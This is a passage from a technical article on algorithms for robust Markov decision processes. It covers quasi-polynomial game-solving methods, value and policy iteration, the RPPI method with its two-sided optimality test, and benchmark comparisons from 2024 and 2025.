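For $t = 2$ and $m = 3$ this is 11. A 2023 algorithm by Chatterjee and other co-authors solves a game with $N$ states, treewidth $k$ and rewards of size at most $W$ in time $O((kN^2 \log NW)^{k \log N})$. When $t$ and $m$ are constants, $k$ is too, so the running time is quasi-polynomial.

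The bound helps with few of the paper's own test models. The treewidth of Frozen Lake grows with the side of the grid. In a contamination model, the environment can move the process from any state to any other, so the treewidth is as large as it can be. Even where the condition holds, the bound can be too large to be useful at realistic sizes. With 1,000 states, $t = 2$, $m = 3$ and rewards up to 10, the bound is about $10^{848}$, ignoring the hidden constants, whereas the agent has only about $10^{477}$ pure positional policies to try.

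### The October 2026 algorithms

In October 2026 researchers removed the treewidth condition. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, give a deterministic method for finding the fixed point of a map $f$, the point $x^*$ with $f(x^*) = x^*$. In a discounted game, $x$ is the list of estimated state values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $f$ updates each estimate by looking one step ahead. The true values are the fixed point, and $f$ brings any two lists closer together:

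$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert_\infty \le (1-\beta)\, \lVert x - y \rVert_\infty$$

The norm is the largest difference in any coordinate, and $\beta$ is 1 minus the discount factor.

Value iteration applies $f$ repeatedly and is slow when $\beta$ is small. Cutting the initial error by a factor of a million takes about 1,375 rounds at a discount factor of 0.99 and 13.8 million at 0.999999. Solving some games exactly requires a $\beta$ that is exponentially small in the length of the input.

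Soleymani and Farina instead keep a cube that contains $x^*$ and shrink it. If the cube has side $D$, then in each coordinate at least one of the opposite faces is at least $D/2$ away from $x^*$, so that face can move inward by $D/8$ without excluding $x^*$. Each round reduces the side to seven eighths of its length, so 104 rounds reduce it by a factor of a million, whatever $\beta$ is.

The hard part is deciding which face to move. The algorithm first splits the coordinates into two halves, solves each half recursively with the other held at the cube's centre, and combines the answers into one test point. The direction in which $f$ moves that point shows which face is safe, but this label is reliable only when $x^*$ is extremely close to a face. The algorithm therefore shifts the faces slightly, collects many such labels and takes weighted votes. This adapts boosting, a machine-learning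 technique that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones. With $d$ coordinates, accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a constant $C$, the total cost is at most

$$\left(\log \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)^{C \log^2 d}$$

When the logarithm in the base is polynomial in $d$, this is $\exp(O(\log^3 d))$, which is quasi-polynomial.

Soleymani and Farina apply the method to simple stochastic games and, through Andersson and Miltersen's equivalences, to turn-based stochastic games with long-run average payoffs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers by an internal OpenAI model, lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for the same class of games, as well as for mean-payoff and parity games. Unlike Soleymani and Farina's method, these algorithms rely on monotonicity, which means that raising one state's estimate never lowers another's update.

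The translation from robust MDPs to games has linear size, so either game result implies a quasi-polynomial algorithm for long-run average polytopic robust MDPs, whatever their treewidth or number of actions. This is a deduction from the game results and the 2024 reduction, and it assumes that the input lists the vertices of the uncertainty polytopes.

The improvement is asymptotic. With constants ignored, $\exp(\ln^3 n)$ stays below $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ only from about 73 million states, where both are near $10^{2580}$. At 1,000 states the older expression is about 3 billion and the newer one about $10^{143}$. Including the constants makes the newer bound even larger. For a problem with only two coordinates, such as the discounted machine, the limit from Soleymani and Farina's analysis is more than $10^{23}$ voting rounds for a single set of labels. These are upper limits and the algorithm may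 stop far sooner, but the bound is not a reason to choose it for a small model.

### Is there a polynomial-time algorithm?

A quasi-polynomial algorithm is further evidence against NP-hardness only if the exponential time hypothesis holds. This long-standing assumption about how hard logical satisfiability problems are implies that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the hypothesis, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). The argument that the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard because it is in both NP and coNP does not depend on the hypothesis.

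The same month, Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, called finding a polynomial-time algorithm "a major open problem" even for mean-payoff games, the special case without chance moves. A polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs would solve that problem, because games can also be translated into robust MDPs.

Dorfman and Zwick also prove that finding optimal strategies for a mean-payoff game is as hard, up to polynomial factors, when the values of all states are known as when they are not. This holds even if one player's optimal strategy is known too. A best response to that strategy may not itself be optimal. In the machine example, if the environment sets the breakdown probability to 0.393 after fast and 0.125 after slow, the operator earns 5.6 at either speed. That environment policy is optimal and fast is a best response to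 it, but fast guarantees only 5.

Two other recent results are close to the question but don't answer it. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo's *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) covers only average running time after small random changes to the input, in games without chance moves. OpenAI has announced a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization. The algorithm improves the bound for checking a guessed policy, since the check is a linear program, but it doesn't provide a way to find the policy.

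### Discounted rewards and compact descriptions

For discounted rewards, the threshold question is also in NP and coNP, and the sub-exponential bound holds with the same corrections. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is a fixed constant, a polynomial-time algorithm has been known since 2013. If $\gamma$ is part of the input, it can be very close to 1. For example, $\gamma = 1 - 2^{-50}$ takes only 50 binary digits to write, but a running time proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ then includes a factor of about $10^{15}$.

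All these results measure the size of the input by the list of the uncertainty sets' vertices. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* studies discounted models whose uncertainty sets are given by linear inequalities, the usual format in practice. A few inequalities can describe a set with a huge number of vertices, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of vertices may be exponential in the length of this description.

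Evaluating a fixed policy still takes polynomial time. The linear program's constraints must hold for every distribution in the uncertainty set, so it is enough that they hold for the worst one. Finding the worst distribution is a small linear program, which duality replaces with a few extra variables and inequalities in the main program. The threshold question is therefore in NP for (s,a)-rectangular sets. It is also in coNP, because a certificate for a "no" answer needs only one vertex per state-action pair, and each vertex has a short description even when the set has too many vertices to list.

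Soleymani and Farina's algorithm should cover this case too, because it needs only a way to evaluate $f$, and linear programming can do that directly from the inequalities. The algorithm would then solve discounted (s,a)-rectangular models in quasi-polynomial time without listing any vertices.

A polynomial-time algorithm would again solve an old problem. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* shows that discounted robust MDPs are at least as hard as parity games, which have had quasi-polynomial algorithms since 2017 but no known polynomial one. The paper's upper bound is weaker for s-rectangular sets. The best policy may have to randomise, so there may be no short table of actions to guess, and the paper places the threshold question only in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory but possibly in exponential time.

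## Computing a robust policy and checking it

Most programs for robust MDPs use value iteration or policy iteration, although neither has a polynomial worst-case bound for the long-run average. RPPI, which uses policy iteration, solves a sequence of discounted games with discount factors approaching 1. After each game, it tests whether the resulting policies are also optimal for the long-run average.

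### Value iteration

Value iteration works out how much the agent can guarantee over one step, then over two steps, and so on. Let $v_n(s)$ be the guaranteed total reward over $n$ steps from state $s$, with $v_0(s) = 0$. Then

$$v_{n+1}(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ r(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{(s,a)}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v_n(s') \Big]$$

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2025) proves that $v_n(s)/n$ converges to the robust long-run value in every polytopic model, unichain or not.

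Convergence can be slow. Starting from the machine's working state, $v_n$ is 10, 15.75 and 21.41 after one, two and three rounds, and for larger $n$ it is very close to $5.6n + 4.64$. The average $v_n/n$ is then $5.6 + 4.64/n$, which takes 4,640 rounds to come within 0.001 of the true value.

The growth per round, $v_{n+1} - v_n$, is within 0.001 of 5.6 by the eighth round. Relative value iteration uses this growth to estimate the long-run average reward, and subtracts a reference state's value after each round to keep the numbers small. It needs a unichain model, because otherwise the growth can differ between states. The model must also be aperiodic, meaning the process does not return to its states on a fixed cycle. If a process alternates between rewards of 1 and 0, the growth also alternates instead of settling at the average of 1/2.

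The robust value iteration in Wang and colleagues' *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* makes one discounted update per round while raising the discount factor $\gamma_t$ towards 1:

$$V_{t+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ (1-\gamma_t)\, r(s,a) + \gamma_t \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{(s,a)}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_t(s') \Big]$$

With $\gamma_t = t/(t+1)$ the estimate $V_t$ is exactly $v_t/t$, so on the machine this schedule also takes 4,640 rounds.

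### Policy iteration

In a discounted game, each round of policy iteration computes Min's best reply to Max's current policy and the resulting values. It then changes Max's action in every state where another action would earn more, using those values for the states that follow. When no change helps, Max's policy is optimal.

With a discount factor of 0.879 per step, running the machine fast guarantees 46.3 from the working state and 36.3 from the broken one. Taking one slow step and then running fast guarantees 46.6 from the working state, so policy iteration switches to running slow, which guarantees 48.3. Taking one fast step before running slow would now guarantee only 47.9, so the method stops after two rounds. Value iteration at the same discount factor takes about 107 rounds to cut its error by a factor of a million, but each round takes less computation because policy iteration solves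 a whole MDP to find each best reply.

### From discounted rewards to the long-run average

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why such policies exist in finite models. Once both players fix pure positional policies, the discounted reward is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$. Two such functions are either identical or equal at only finitely many points, and there are finitely many pairs of policies. The ranking of the pairs therefore stops changing at some threshold below 1, and a policy that is optimal for one discount factor above that threshold is optimal for all of them. The discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$ tends to the long-run average as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so these policies are also average-optimal.

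In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille extend the link between discounted and average reward to all compact (s,a)-rectangular sets, without a unichain assumption. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is above some threshold, every pure positional policy that is optimal for the discounted reward is also average-optimal. The proof does not compute the threshold, and they leave finding it efficiently as an open question. They also show that Blackwell-optimal policies can fail to exist when the sets have badly behaved curved boundaries, because the better of two actions can change infinitely often as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This cannot happen with polytopes or with common curved sets such as Kullback-Leibler balls.

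Without (s,a)-rectangularity, raising the discount factor can lead to a useless policy. *Beyond discounted returns* shows this with a game called the Big Match, in which the agent either stops or continues at each step. The environment fixes a probability $p$ that applies to both actions. Stopping gives a reward of 1 forever with probability $p$ and 0 forever otherwise, while continuing earns 1 with probability $1-p$ at each step. The best discounted policy stops with a small probability at each step. If $p = 0$, that policy eventually stops and earns 0 forever, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. An agent that tosses one coin at the start to decide whether to stop immediately or never guarantees an average of 1/2.

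### RPPI and its test

RPPI, as Chatterjee and colleagues define it, has five steps:

1. Build the two-player game from the robust MDP.
2. Set $\gamma = 1/2$.
3. Solve the discounted game by policy iteration. This gives a policy $\sigma$ for Max and a policy $\pi$ for Min.
4. Test whether the pair is optimal for the long-run average.
5. If it is, return $\sigma$ and the value. If not, replace $\gamma$ by $(1+\gamma)/2$ and go back to step 3.

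Each failed test halves the distance from $\gamma$ to 1, so $\gamma$ eventually passes the threshold and the loop ends.

The test checks $\sigma$ and $\pi$ in the same way as the certificates for the threshold question, by solving an ordinary MDP for each. With $\pi$ fixed, it finds the most that Max can earn, and with $\sigma$ fixed, the least to which Min can hold Max. If $g$ is the long-run average and $w$ the value of the game, then

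$$\min_{\pi'} g(\sigma, \pi') \;\le\; w \;\le\; \max_{\sigma'} g(\sigma', \pi)$$

If the two outer numbers are equal, both policies are optimal. In a multichain model, these numbers can depend on the starting state, but for a plan that begins at the initial state, they only need to be equal there.

A failed test still gives lower and upper bounds on the value. The left-hand number is what $\sigma$ guarantees, and no other policy can improve on that guarantee by more than the gap between the bounds. A user who accepts a small gap can stop early, although RPPI itself does not offer this.

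Skipping the test and stopping when the policy no longer changes would be unsafe. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct models with only two policies in which the discounted optimum switches back and forth at discount factors of one's choosing. A policy that is optimal for several rounds in a row may therefore stop being optimal in a later round.

### The run on the machine

The game discounts every move, and a full step takes two moves, so its discount factor is $\gamma^2$. As before, the environment picks the highest breakdown probability. Multiplying the discounted rewards by $1-\gamma^2$ puts them on the scale of a reward per step. In the units of the original rewards, the guarantees from the working state are

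$$\text{fast: } 10 - 5\gamma^2, \qquad \text{slow: } \frac{7(2-\gamma^2)}{2 - 0.75\gamma^2}$$

They are equal at $\gamma^2 = 0.8$, or $\gamma \approx 0.894$. Below that point fast is better, and above it slow is.

| $\gamma$ | $\gamma^2$ | Fast, discounted | Slow, discounted | Policy found | Its guaranteed average | Max's best average against $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 8.75 | 6.76 | fast | 5 | 5.6 |
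| 3/4 | 0.563 | 7.19 | 6.38 | fast | 5 | 5.6 |
| 7/8 | 0.766 | 6.17 | 6.06 | fast | 5 | 5.6 |
| 15/16 | 0.879 | 5.61 | 5.85 | slow | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The first three tests fail with a gap of 0.6. The fourth succeeds, and RPPI returns *slow* with a value of 5.6. If the game had discounted only once per full step, RPPI would have chosen *slow* one round earlier, at $\gamma = 7/8$. The extra discounting cannot change the final answer, because $\gamma^2$ tends to 1 as $\gamma$ does.

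### Why there is no polynomial bound

The threshold can be very close to 1. Suppose one action earns 10 per step but has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the machine each time, while another earns 1 per step and is safe. The long-run average is 0 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one. But the risky action has the higher discounted reward until the per-step discount factor reaches about $1 - 1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, and RPPI finds the safe action only in its 25th round.

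Twenty-five rounds are not many. In general, Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the threshold is at most $1 - \eta$, where

$$\eta = \frac{1}{2N^{N/2+2}(L+1)^N}, \qquad N = 2|S|-1, \qquad L = 2|S|\, r_\infty\, m^{2|S|}\, 4^{|S|}$$

All rewards and vertex probabilities are fractions with the common denominator $m$, and $r_\infty$ bounds the numerators of the rewards. For the machine, $m = 40$ and $r_\infty = 400$, which gives an $\eta$ of about $4 \times 10^{-35}$, while the true threshold is 0.8. Even this pessimistic $\eta$ requires only about 115 rounds, and the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

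The cost of each round is the obstacle. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the discounted solver, by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2013), as running in polynomial time, but that result is for a constant discount factor, and RPPI keeps raising it. Even for ordinary MDPs, the bound that Grand-Clément and Petrik quote for policy iteration is

$$O\left( \frac{|S|^2 |A|}{1-\gamma} \log \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \right)$$

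rounds. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ doubles every time RPPI raises $\gamma$, a polynomial number of increases can make this bound exponential. The quasi-polynomial algorithms of October 2026 avoid the problem because their cost depends only on the logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Floating-point precision also limits the number of rounds, because standard double-precision arithmetic has no number between $1 - 2^{-53}$ and 1. A program using this arithmetic can raise $\gamma$ for at most 53 rounds before $\gamma$ becomes exactly 1.

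### The experiments of 2024

Chatterjee and colleagues compared RPPI with Wang and colleagues' robust value iteration and robust relative value iteration. They wrote the programs in Python, used the model checker Storm to solve the MDPs in the test, and ran everything on a desktop-class processor with 16 GB of memory.

Their Frozen Lake grids have sides of 2 to 10 cells, and rewards rise towards the bottom right corner. The environment can raise the probability of moving to one neighbouring cell by up to 0.2 and lowers the others evenly. A unichain version replaces the holes that trap the agent with walls, so that robust value iteration can run on it too. These are some of the times in seconds:

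| Grid | RPPI, unichain | Robust value iteration, unichain | RPPI, multichain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.0 | 156.8 | 0.6 |
| 6×6 | 6.1 | 1,232.6 | 53.7 |
| 8×8 | 3.7 | 7,383.6 | 104.8 |
| 10×10 | 23.7 | timed out | 231.4 |

On the unichain grids, RPPI averaged 7.8 seconds over all nine sizes. Robust value iteration finished eight of the sizes and averaged 2,341.5 seconds on them. RPPI averaged 5.8 seconds on those eight, about 400 times faster. On the multichain grids, RPPI averaged 67.6 seconds, and its slowest run took 231.4 seconds.

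The other test used the contamination model, with randomly generated transitions and rewards. RPPI was considerably faster than robust value iteration but slower than robust relative value iteration, which can exploit this model's unichain, aperiodic structure. So the experiments support RPPI over one slow form of value iteration, but they don't show that policy iteration is faster in general.

Neither form of value iteration has a practical stopping rule, so Chatterjee and colleagues stopped each one when it came within 0.001 of RPPI's answer. This favored value iteration, since a real user would not have that answer. RPPI's stopping test accepted a gap below $10^{-5}$ instead of exact equality, to allow for rounding errors. That tolerance is absolute, so rewards of around $10^{-5}$ need rescaling first.

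The largest grid has only 100 states, which says little about industrial models.

### Choosing a solver today

Meggendorfer and colleagues published a faster alternative at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, a form of value iteration that never builds the game. Each update needs only the smallest value of $\sum p(s')\,v(s')$ over the uncertainty set, which can be found quickly. For an interval set, one gives every successor its lower bound and then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the successor that is worst for the agent. With 20 successors and bounds of 0 and 0.1, the ten worst successors get 0.1 each, and there is no need to list the set's 184,756 vertices. L1 balls allow a similar shortcut, and linear programming handles polytopes given by inequalities. The method also accepts some curved sets, such as Euclidean balls, which RPPI cannot handle.

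The method can also guarantee its precision by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the value and stopping when they are close enough. But the upper bounds can get stuck too high. Suppose the agent can move back and forth between two states for no reward, or leave for a single reward of 1. If both states start with an upper bound of 5, neither bound ever falls, because each is updated from the other. Meggendorfer and colleagues prevent this by merging such groups of states into one. For the long-run average, they give the merged state an extra action that ends the process with a reward equal to the average from staying in the group.

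For the long-run average, this guarantee requires constant support, meaning that all distributions in an uncertainty set allow the same successors. The machine's original ranges meet this condition because a breakdown is always possible, but ranges estimated from data may not. For example, the 95% set from 16 fast steps and 2 breakdowns includes a machine that never breaks at fast speed. At the same breakdown rate, it takes about 120 steps to exclude such a machine.

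Meggendorfer and colleagues reran the 2024 program against their own, with a time limit of 15 minutes:

| Model | Their tool | RPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Multichain lake, 10×10 | under 1 s | 26 s |
| Multichain lake, 15×15 | 2 s | timed out |
| Multichain lake, 100×100 | 12 s | timed out |
| Contamination, 75 states | under 1 s | 70 s |
| Contamination, 100 states | under 1 s | out of memory |

They also report solving models with over a million states in under a minute. Their tool is written in Java and takes the uncertainty sets in compact form, so the comparison reflects more than the difference in algorithms. They attribute RPPI's slowness mainly to the exponential size of the game. These models have few vertices per state-action pair (one per state in the contamination model and a handful in the lake model), so that explanation fits them less well than it fits interval sets with many successors.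 The game for the 100-state contamination model still contains up to 110 million probabilities, which is a lot for a Python program to process.

For a model with constant support, the 2025 tool is better because it is faster and bounds its own error. If the support is not constant, Meggendorfer and colleagues offer either value iteration with no reliable stopping rule for the long-run average or a guaranteed method that builds the game. RPPI is then a reasonable option for small polytopic models. For larger ones, a user can run value iteration without vertex lists, record the choices it makes for both sides, and apply RPPI's test to them. The test works no matter how the policies were found, and linear programming can do both halves of it without listing vertices.

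Relative value iteration is still a good choice for a model that is known to be unichain and aperiodic. In the 2025 comparison it solved the contamination models with 50 and 75 states in under a second, as fast as the new tool. But checking whether an arbitrary MDP is unichain is NP-hard, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note, so the user needs an argument from the structure of the problem, such as that repair always returns the machine to work. Many newer learning methods assume a unichain model, or the stricter condition that every state can be reached from every other under every policy. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* states that some of these methods rely on incorrect claims about when the underlying equations have a solution, but it does not name the methods. If the uncertainty sets are known polytopes, the two-sided test can check the policies from these methods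 too.
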